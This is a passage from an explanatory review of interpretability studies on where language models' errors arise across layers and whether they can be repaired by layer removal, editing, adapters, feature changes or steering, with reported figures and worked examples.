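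The components that promote answering evidently also carry much of the information about which questions the model should answer, so they are not simply faulty. Removing them should have made the models decline more often, but the models switched from declining to answering far more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). Removing them also lowered the margin's AUC for telling answerable from unanswerable questions by an average of 0.17.

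*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* found a similar division by depth in Qwen3-1.7B. A probe that predicted whether the model would refuse or make something up improved steadily up to the last layer, while a probe for correct answers did best near the middle.

### Wrong in the middle, right at the end

A mistake in an earlier layer doesn't always reach the output. In *Wrong Before Right*, Deng tested 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on questions they almost always answered correctly, and checked whether they had favoured the wrong answer in an earlier layer.

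The main test used 278 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair have the same candidate answers and differ only in a word or phrase that reverses which one is right. In an invented example, "The guard allows entry, so entry is" could become "The guard forbids entry, so entry is", with the candidates "permitted" and "banned". Deng used the logit lens to read the margin between the candidates after every layer of each run, and subtracted one from the other:

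difference(l) = margin_a(l) − margin_b(l)

The numbers for the invented pair might be as follows.

| | Middle layer | Final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Margin of "permitted", "allows" prompt | +0.5 | +2.0 |
| Margin of "permitted", "forbids" prompt | +1.5 | −3.0 |
| Difference | −1.0 | +5.0 |

Both final answers are right. In the middle layer, the lens favours "permitted" in both runs. This may only reflect a bias toward that word, and the subtraction removes any such bias. The remaining difference shows that "forbids" moved the margin the wrong way. If the model hadn't processed "forbids" yet, the difference would be close to zero.

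Deng calls this a wrong-dip. Its size is the largest difference between 25% and 90% of the way through the model whose sign is opposite to that of the final difference. In the example, the size is 1.0 if no other layer in that range has a larger opposite-sign difference. Because the measure takes the largest value from many layers, random variation alone will tend to inflate it.

The dip could also be an artefact of the lens. To rule this out, Deng used a form of activation patching, moving hidden states from the middle layers into a neutral prompt and letting the model continue. In the 12 Qwen2.5 models, these states pushed the output toward the wrong answer. This shows that they can produce the error in another prompt, even though later layers overcame it in the original one.

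The transplants also showed that the lens can mislead. In Llama, the lens gave an average dip of 0.72, while the transplant test gave 0.023, about 30 times less. The lens alone would have suggested that Llama strongly favours wrong answers in its middle layers, when there was almost no such effect. The tuned lens didn't resolve the discrepancy. The dip shrank when Deng trained that lens on the same kind of prompts, and returned when the training text was more general. Deng attributes this to the first version having learned to correct for the dip itself, and therefore relies on the transplants to compare model families.

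If late layers correct these wrong preferences, weakening the late layers should bring the errors back. Deng multiplied everything that the last 15% of layers added to the residual stream by a factor α:

h(L) = h(k) + α × (sum of what the layers after k add)

With α at 0, these late layers contribute nothing. In a 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the original pairs fell only from 0.98 to 0.95, but the failures were concentrated in the pairs with large dips. In the third of pairs with the largest dips, 11.0% of answers changed, compared with none in the third with the smallest. In a second set of 200 pairs, which tested whether models could keep track of who did what to whom, 29.3% changed in the top third and 3.4% in the bottom third.

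Some of this association is built into the test. When the last 15% of layers add nothing, the output is the logit lens reading at 85% of the model's depth. That depth is within the range where the lens measured the dip, so a pair that fails must already have had a wrong reading there.

Other kinds of damage provide more independent evidence. When Deng removed half the channels from MLP blocks in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, pairs with large dips again failed more often. When Deng instead stored the model's parameters with less precision, the dip didn't predict which pairs would fail, but a small final margin did to some extent. The dip is therefore more than a general sign of a fragile answer. Because it also predicts failures from damage in the middle layers, it must reflect more than how much an answer depends on late correction.

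A test of final answers can't detect a dip, just as the final margin couldn't distinguish the invented Models A and B. The dip matters when someone changes the model, for instance by removing layers so it runs on cheaper hardware. A fault that the late layers had been correcting may then appear in the output.

It is less clear how often this happens in ordinary use. When models answered 96 short scenarios in free text, removing the late contributions changed 50% of answers with large dips and 36% of those with small ones, a gap that could be due to chance. The contrast returned when Deng compared the probabilities of complete answer phrases instead, with changes in 48% of large-dip cases and 0% of small-dip cases in Qwen-7B.

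### Arithmetic that gets worse on the way

In arithmetic, a correct result may appear in one layer and be gone in the next. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, found that models of different sizes and families represent numbers in nearly the same way, as combinations of waves. A single feature rises and falls regularly as the number increases, and several features with different wavelengths together identify one number. The researchers built a probe with the same structure:

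score(r) = Σ z_j · a_j · sin(f_j · r + φ_j)

Here r is a candidate number from 0 to 999, and z_j is the j-th value that the probe extracts from the hidden state. The probe learns the height a_j, frequency f_j and starting point φ_j of each wave. Its reading is the number r with the highest score.

They then gave models prompts of the form "The result of 12 × 7 is" and trained a probe at each layer to predict the correct result. In Llama 3.2 3B, the probes' predictions generally got closer to the correct result from layer to layer, but a few layers moved them further away. When a model's written answer was wrong, a probe at some layer often still predicted the correct result.

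| | Subtraction | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | 99.8% | 90.4% | 5.9% |
| Wrong answers for which some layer's probe gave the right result | 56.8% | 26.3% | 94.4% |

The last row overstates how much the model had computed, because a single success in any layer counts. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so if the probe at each layer were right only 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least one would be right in 95% of cases. A probe trained on correct results may also do part of the calculation itself. The subtraction figure is based on very few errors.

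Removing layers gives more direct evidence. Štefánik and colleagues chose three layers each for multiplication and division, the ones that most often turned a correct reading into an incorrect one, and removed them one at a time. Accuracy improved in four of the six cases. Removing layer 4 raised multiplication accuracy from 90.4% to 92.9%. In division, every removal helped, reducing errors by 27% to 64%. Applied to the accuracy in the table, the largest reduction would take division from 6% to about 66%. Such a large gain from removing one layer suggests that the original failures may have had a simpler cause than lost arithmetic, such as how the model formatted its answers. The researchers caution that the probes found very few correct results in the lower layers, which limits how widely the method can be used.

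In another experiment, researchers pulled the hidden states in later layers toward the wave pattern of the correct number. This fixed up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. The method requires knowing the correct result in advance, so it tests how models use these patterns but can't repair unknown errors.

The choice of method mattered here too. When a long number was split into several tokens, the wave-based probe could read the preceding token's value from the last token with 99% accuracy. The tuned lens recovered such values about half the time at best, so someone relying on it could have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the information.

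### Failing to see and failing to know

Some errors begin when a model misinterprets its input. *Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues, 2026) studied such errors in four vision-language models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Shown a picture of Mukden Palace, which is in the Chinese city of Shenyang, a model mistook it for the Forbidden City and answered that it was in Beijing. Shown a pale tussock moth, which lives in Europe and Asia, the model recognised it but said it came from the east coast of North America. Both answers name the wrong place, and a reader can't tell from the answer alone whether the model misidentified the subject or got a fact about it wrong.

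The researchers used 4,863 questions about celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings, and 2,116 about plants and animals. They had already discarded any question that a model could answer with a blank picture. They then sorted each model's answers with a series of tests:

1. Ask whether the picture shows the correct person, place or thing, and repeat the question with three wrong names of the same type. A model that doesn't get all four right has failed to recognise it.
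2. If the model passes, ask the original question.
3. If the answer is wrong, ask again with the name included. A correct answer now means that the model had the fact but couldn't retrieve it from the picture. Another wrong answer means that the fact is probably missing.

| Outcome, range across the four models | Plants and animals | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings |
|---|---|---|
| Not recognised | 6–26% | 9–23% |
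| Recognised, fact not retrieved | 13–21% | 14–21% |
| Recognised, fact missing | 51–64% | 37–38% |

Missing facts were usually the largest group, so most of these errors would remain even with perfect recognition. The middle group is the hardest to interpret, because a model may pass the first test by telling a species apart from three randomly chosen ones without recognising it precisely enough to retrieve facts about it. Including the name would then help by improving recognition.

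Vo and colleagues separated these stages of the task by asking further questions, not by comparing layers. But they cite two studies that connect the middle group to depth, according to which a vision-language model may recognise what is in a picture only after the layers that normally retrieve facts about it. Each step could then work by itself, and the error would come from their order.

The researchers also tested whether hidden states could reveal the type of failure before the model began to answer. Their probes combined states from several middle and late layers and were scored by PR-AUC, on which a perfect probe scores 100 and guessing scores roughly the percentage of positive cases. Probes at the last image token scored 86.7 at predicting whether the model would recognise the subject, compared with 74.5 for guessing. Once a model had recognised the subject, probes at the end of the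 prompt scored 62.7 at predicting a correct answer, compared with 29.6 for guessing. But they could barely distinguish missing facts from facts the model couldn't retrieve (53.5, compared with 49.8 for guessing), and the best predictor based on the model's answers scored almost as high (52.4).

In a final experiment, GPT-5 gave each model help, such as the name of the subject or a relevant fact, based on the predicted type of failure. Accuracy rose by 31 to 39 percentage points. Most of the gain usually came from supplying missing facts, which would help with many wrong answers regardless of the diagnosis. The researchers compared the results only with those of models that received no help.

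### What decides where an error begins

The size of the dip depends partly on the task. In the transplant test on Qwen2.5-7B, Deng found an average dip of 0.16 for negation and 0.47 for questions about who did what to whom. In Llama-3-8B, the figures were 0.05 and 0.29. Keeping track of two participants and their roles apparently leaves more for the late layers to correct. But the dips didn't grow steadily when Deng made the questions harder by adding distracting details or further relations.

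Results also differ between model families. The table shows how much larger the dip was in models trained to follow instructions than in their base models, again measured using transplants.

| Model | Change in dip after instruction training |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | +0.007 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +0.140 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.138 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.169 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.182 |
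| Mistral-7B | +0.058 |
| Llama-3-8B | −0.028 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.031 |

Instruction training increased the dip in the larger Qwen2.5 models and slightly reduced it in Llama. The two smallest changes in Qwen2.5 and the change in Qwen3 could be due to chance. Qwen3 comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5, so its result may mean that the training method matters more than the developer's general design, but one uncertain figure can't establish this.

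Experiments that vary only the training are better evidence. Deng fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B in two ways on the same data, and both raised accuracy on new examples to 100%. Ordinary training on correct answers increased the dip from 0.129 to 0.360, while adding a penalty for wrong margins in the middle layers reduced it to 0.043. The model with ordinary training therefore depended much more on late correction, a difference that can't be seen in the accuracy of its answers.

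Training may also affect whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, hidden states in Llama 3.2 3B predicted correct answers 21 to 25 percentage points better than the question alone did, a much larger advantage than in Qwen3-1.7B or Gemma 2 2B. One possible reason, according to the paper, is that Llama 3's developers looked for questions that the model answered confidently but wrongly, and trained it to decline them. The published reports on Qwen3 and Gemma describe no such step. This training would directly address the Karpathy error, but a comparison of three models can't rule out other differences between them as the cause.

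The same training can change different depths in different models. Deng trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse a preference, and after 150 training steps both gave the new preference in every answer. In Qwen, the old preference was still visible in the middle layers, and the new one became dominant 64% of the way through the model, compared with 52% for the base model's original preference. In Llama, the new preference became dominant at 41%, slightly earlier than the 44% in its base model. Deng describes the change in Qwen as a late patch and the change in Llama as a rewrite in the middle layers. However, these depths come from the logit lens, which the transplant test had shown to be least reliable in Llama.

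## Does knowing the layer show where to repair the error?

The cases described so far give mixed support for repairing an error at the layer where it was found. A change at layer 10 corrected the comparison of 9.8 and 9.11, although the failure became visible only at layer 25. Intervening at the late layers that wrote wrong signs helped reverse them in four of the models that Agarwal and colleagues studied, but not in Phi-4, where the late pattern was clearest.

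### Editing facts in other layers

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They located each fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching. First they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's name, which made the right answer much less probable. Then they restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time and measured the tracing effect, which is the share of the lost probability that came back.

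Next they edited each fact with ROME, a method that rewrites the weights of one MLP block so that the model gives a new answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. If facts were best edited where the model stores them, edits would work best in layers with a large tracing effect. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

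These percentages partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% of the maximum in every layer tested except the last, so tracing had little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variation.

They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what several others have contributed, which would make many layers suitable for editing a fact. Tracing shows where the model carries the fact during a run, which may not be the best place to change it. The main experiment replaced true answers with false ones in short factual prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about repairing a model's own mistakes.

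### Typos in five models

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate*, Labiosa, Buff and colleagues (2026) studied failures they caused by damaging the text of problems from GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. They added typos, scanning errors, stray spaces, swapped capitals, speech-like spellings or words that sound like the right ones. They then measured three things in five models with 3.8 to 9 billion parameters.

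The first was sensitivity, or how far the damage moved the hidden states at each layer:

shift(l) = 1 − cos(h_clean(l), h_damaged(l))

Both states are averages over the tokens of the problem, and cos is their cosine similarity. The shift is 0 if the two states point in the same direction.

To test causality, the researchers took problems that a model solved in the clean version but not in the damaged one. They inserted the clean hidden state at one layer into the damaged run and counted how many answers became right. As a check, they also replaced the states at every layer, which should restore nearly all the answers. This restored the right answer for 100% of the problems in Phi-3.5 and 90% in Llama 3, but for no more than 67% in the other three models, so the patching results for those three are unreliable.

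To measure repair, they attached an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to about five neighbouring layers and left the rest of the model unchanged. They trained the adapter on damaged problems with correct solutions and checked whether accuracy improved on other damaged problems.

The table shows how similarly the three measures ranked the layers of each model. A correlation of +1 means the same ranking and −1 the reverse.

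| Model | Shift and patching | Shift and repair | Patching and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | −0.88 | −0.55 | +0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | −0.72 | +0.63 | −0.64 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.75 | +0.69 | −0.73 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.39 | +0.09 | +0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.03 | +0.41 | −0.17 |

The negative correlations between shift and patching in Phi-3.5 and Llama 3 are the firmest result. Most of the correlations with repair could be due to chance. Neighbouring layers behave so similarly that, by the researchers' estimate, each correlation rests on the equivalent of three to five independent observations.

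The damage spread through the models in two patterns. In Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, the shift started small and grew towards the output, which the researchers call late accumulation. In Phi-3.5 and Gemma 2, it started large and had shrunk by 21% to 60% by the last layer, which they call spike and suppress. Late accumulation was stronger in larger models. In Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, the average shift in the last third of the layers was 1.6 times that in the first third, and with 14 billion it was 4.1 times.

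In Llama 3, the shift builds up in the late layers, which helps to explain why the layers with the largest shift were not the best ones to patch. Patching worked best at layer 1, because restoring an early state stops a small shift before it grows. This explanation fits Phi-3.5 less well, because its early layers, where patching worked best, already had a large shift.

### Adapters that made things worse

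Most of the adapters lowered accuracy on the damaged problems. The table gives the change in percentage points for the three models whose results the researchers considered usable.

| Layers adapted | Phi-3.5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | −1.4 | −0.6 | −2.5 |
| 5–9 | −0.9 | −4.0 | −6.4 |
| 10–14 (Qwen: 8–11) | −5.3 | −7.8 | not tested |
| 15–19 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −2.7 |
| 20–24 (Qwen: 20–23) | −0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
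| 27–31 (Qwen: 24–27) | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| All | −8.6 | −13.6 | −9.9 |

Labiosa and colleagues attribute this to what they call cascade disruption. A patch inserts the correct state into one failed run, whereas an adapter has to learn a general correction and apply it to every input, which changes what every later layer receives. When the researchers gave the adapted models clean problems, the hidden states matched the original model's up to the adapter and differed in every layer after it. The total disturbance was largest for the earliest adapters, but the middle adapters reduced accuracy the most, so the size of the disturbance can't be the full explanation.

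The researchers advise against placing adapters where the shift is largest or patching works best, and recommend the deepest layers by default. The table supports the second recommendation better than the first. In Phi-3.5, patching worked best in layers 1 to 8, and adapters there did much less harm than those in layers 10 to 14. In Llama 3, the shift was largest near the output, where adapters also did best. Neither measure was consistently right or wrong about where to repair the error.

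The training may have caused part of the harm. An adapter on all the layers could in principle learn to change only the last five and so match the deepest adapter, but it did far worse and lowered accuracy on clean problems by 8 to 14 points. In Mistral, one harmful adapter had almost no effect after the researchers retrained it with smaller steps. The harm was also much smaller in a multiple-choice test, perhaps because a disturbance builds up over a long written solution. The largest clear loss in that test was 1.8 points.

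### Answers lost to a harmless rewording

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) made gentler changes to GSM8K problems, none of which affected the solution. They replaced the characters' names or changed how numbers were written, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but not the reworded one. They then took 60 flips from each model and tried patching one layer at a time, at the positions where the two texts differed.

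| Model | Problems flipped | Flips that patching one layer restored | Flips repaired by steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 33.5% | 43 of 60 | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 45.1% | 3 of 60 | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.8% | 0 of 60 | 7.2% |

Han and colleagues call Llama's failures localised, Mistral's distributed and Qwen's entangled, and conclude that the type predicts how hard a failure is to repair. As they expected, Llama's failures were the easiest to repair, but three models are little evidence for such a rule. Even in Llama, steering, which adds the average difference between the original and reworded problems' hidden states, restored only 12% of the answers. Patching restored 72%, but it used the hidden state from the same problem's successful run, which an engineer wouldn't have for a new problem.

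Low recovery implies that no single replacement of this kind was enough, but a single layer could still have mattered. When the researchers switched off one MLP block at a time, at least one of these removals gave the right answer in 29 of Qwen's 60 flips, although with that many attempts some will succeed by luck.

The patching method may also partly explain why no answers were restored in Qwen. Restoring the changed words in the first few layers should nearly recreate the original problem, and so restore at least some answers. "$5" and "5 dollars" can contain different numbers of tokens, so some patches may have put a state at the wrong word. The analysis also focused on the position of the final answer, but the reasoning may have gone wrong many tokens earlier.

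Han and colleagues tried ROME on Qwen's failures as well. It scored −1.1%, a net loss, and most of the edited outputs were malformed.

### Features that predict errors but rarely correct them

A repair could also target a feature instead of a whole layer. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sparse autoencoders on two small Gemma 3 models and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. Classifiers based on the features at the end of the prompt distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an average AUC of 0.715.

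Many of the features tracked surface properties of the test. For example, a feature might be active whenever the right answer was A, and so predict errors in a model that avoids answering A. The researchers scored each feature on how much it depended on four such properties: the answer's letter, the prompt's format, the order of the options, and the topic or length of the text. They rejected any feature that ranked in the top fifth on at least one of these. This and other requirements reduced about 81,000 candidates to 2,205. They selected 55 of these for experiments, partly by using direct logit attribution to find features that pointed towards the right or the wrong answer.

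They then changed one feature at a time by setting it to zero, setting it to its average, or amplifying it. The table shows how many answers changed.

| Features and where the researchers changed them | Changes made | Average size of margin shift | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected, in the question | 21,110 | 0.158 | 16 | 17 |
| Selected, in the options | 20,170 | 0.216 | 19 | 19 |
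| Random, in the question | 15,150 | 0.135 | 1 | 9 |
| Random, in the options | 13,395 | 0.159 | 7 | 4 |
| HalluSAE, at the end of the prompt | 3,650 | 1.760 | 5 | 9 |

In the question and options together, the selected features moved the margin more than random features did and corrected a larger share of wrong answers, 0.189% compared with 0.058%. But they made 36 right answers wrong while correcting 35 wrong ones. The direction of a feature's effect also varied with the prompt's format and the order of the options.

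HalluSAE, an existing method for finding features linked to hallucinations, moved the margin about ten times as far but didn't correct errors more reliably. Of its 711 features, 95.5% failed the test for surface properties. But the test is strict. If the four rankings were independent, 59% of all features would fail by landing in the top fifth on at least one, so failing doesn't prove that a feature tracks only formatting.

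The experiment is also limited because it changed only one feature at a time, out of thousands. A shift of about 0.2 logits can correct only an answer that was already close. Changing several features together might do more.

### Where a probe reads best

The same problem arises when researchers use probes to choose a layer for steering. In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) studied models that process text, sound and images. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, probes for emotion did best at the last of the 28 layers. Adding a "joy" direction there raised the measured joy of the model's text by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, no more than a random direction did. Adding it at four earlier layers raised joy by 0.55.

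The paper describes this as a 26-fold difference, but that figure compares one layer with four. A single earlier layer, layer 18, gave a rise of 0.15, about seven times the effect at the last layer, and even that could be due to chance. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026), a study of speech recognition, suggests that no fixed rule connects a layer's probe accuracy with the benefit of steering there. The correlation between them was 0.004 in one setting and 0.64 in another.

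### A repair that works

Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, describe a repair called KAPPA that uses two probes at the same layer. The knowledge probe predicts the right option, and the prediction probe predicts the option that the model will choose. When their scores differ, KAPPA changes the hidden state by the smallest amount that makes the prediction scores equal the knowledge scores:

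h′ = h + W (WᵀW)⁻¹ (k − p)

Here h is the original hidden state, h′ is the new one, W holds the prediction probe's weights, and k and p are the knowledge and prediction probes' scores for the options. Suppose the state is (−1, 2), and for one option the prediction probe's score is the first number and the knowledge probe's score is the second. The model then leans against an option that its state supports, so KAPPA changes the state to (2, 2), making the prediction score equal the knowledge score. Unlike ordinary steering, which adds the same direction every time, KAPPA calculates a new correction for each question.

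KAPPA also considers the prediction probe when choosing layers. It first restricts the choice to layers where that probe is accurate enough. From those, it takes the neighbouring layers with the best knowledge probes. In most of the tests, these were intermediate layers. The table shows accuracy when Park and colleagues applied KAPPA to six layers.

| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B before | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe | Qwen2.5 7B before | With KAPPA | Knowledge probe |
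|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 73.5% | 76.3% | 58.8% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Bias about age | 59.9% | 76.8% | 89.1% | 83.2% | 85.5% | 92.5% |
| Bias about religion | 67.6% | 68.8% | 78.1% | 79.6% | 80.5% | 80.3% |
| GSM8K, multiple choice | 32.6% | 36.6% | 36.6% | 47.8% | 49.2% | 50.3% |
| Algorithmic reasoning | 45.1% | 50.1% | 50.7% | 51.0% | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Language reasoning | 59.6% | 60.2% | 63.5% | 61.1% | 63.6% | 66.2% |

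These are accuracies on whole test sets, so they account for any right answers that KAPPA made wrong. The gains are large for Llama on TruthfulQA and on the age questions, and modest elsewhere. They also depend on how many layers KAPPA changes. On the religion questions, changing three layers instead of six raised Llama's accuracy to 76.5%.

KAPPA can only be as good as its knowledge probe. It made little difference on tests of factual and academic knowledge, where the probe was hardly better than the model. Some of its largest gains, on bias questions, may come from the probe learning from the training examples that one option is often right. In about half of these questions, the right answer is that the text doesn't give enough information, an option Llama chose only 13% to 27% of the time. Raising that option's score on every question might achieve part of the same gain, much as a new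 threshold repaired the model that always answered YES.

The method needs labelled examples. Its probes often failed on other datasets, though they transferred better between tasks requiring similar skills. The effect was small in free-form writing. Qwen's accuracy rose from 41.7% to 44.2% on TruthfulQA but fell from 91.6% to 90.7% on GSM8K.

Locating an error can also reduce the number of parameters that need retraining. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared two ways of training models on corrections to failed agent tasks. In a Qwen model, training only the layers that causal tests had identified used 3.3 million adjustable parameters instead of 15 million. It did almost as well on the study's measure of remaining burden (0.225 against 0.205, where lower is better). Results varied too much across five model families to support a general rule.

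### Testing a repair on correct answers

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Interpretability without actionability* why a repair needs its own test. They gave two models 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard that needed attention. Qwen2.5-7B recognised 65 of the hazards, while a probe at layer 23 separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUC of 0.982.

The probe's success probably overstates what Qwen knew. Doctors wrote 200 of the 400 messages for the study, and 132 of those were hazards, compared with 12 of the 200 real messages. A probe that detected only whether a message was real would have had an AUC of about 0.83.

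The researchers then tried several repairs on Qwen and on Steerling-8B, a model whose calculations pass through a layer of named concepts.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Recognised hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: suppress hazard-related concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: suppress random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: set 20 hazard-related features to their level in recognised cases | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
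| Qwen: steer at layer 22 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 |
| Qwen: steer strongly at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The first repair corrected 20% of the missed hazards, but suppressing random concepts corrected even more. The repair also made the model miss more than half of the hazards it had previously recognised, which a test on missed hazards alone would not have shown. Strong steering at layer 23 was the only repair with a clear net gain. These counts exclude false alarms on harmless messages, which matter just as much in practice.

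Whether a repair is worthwhile also depends on how often the model is wrong:

change in accuracy = e × f − (1 − e) × b

Here e is the share of answers that are wrong, f is the share of wrong answers that the repair corrects, and b is the share of right answers that it breaks. The strong steering corrected 24% of wrong answers and broke 6% of right ones. Qwen, which missed 55% of the hazards, gained about 10 percentage points. At the same rates, a model that was wrong only 10% of the time would lose 3 points. The repair breaks even at an error rate of about 20%. A good detector could improve the balance by limiting the repair to answers that are probably wrong, even if the detector and the repair act at different layers.

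Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, argue that researchers should judge interpretability work by whether it leads to concrete decisions and interventions. For errors, this requires separate tests of detection, explanation and repair. A detector has to recognise errors in new answers better than is possible from the output alone. An explanation has to predict what happens when someone changes the suspected cause. A repair has to correct new errors without breaking too many right answers, and to do better than a random change of the same size.

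The scoring must also be sound. In an earlier version of their experiments, Labiosa and colleagues cut off each solution after 100 tokens and counted unfinished ones as wrong. One adapter in Phi-3.5 seemed to raise accuracy by 7.3 points, largely because it made the solutions shorter. When they allowed 512 tokens, the same adapter lowered accuracy by 3.5 points.
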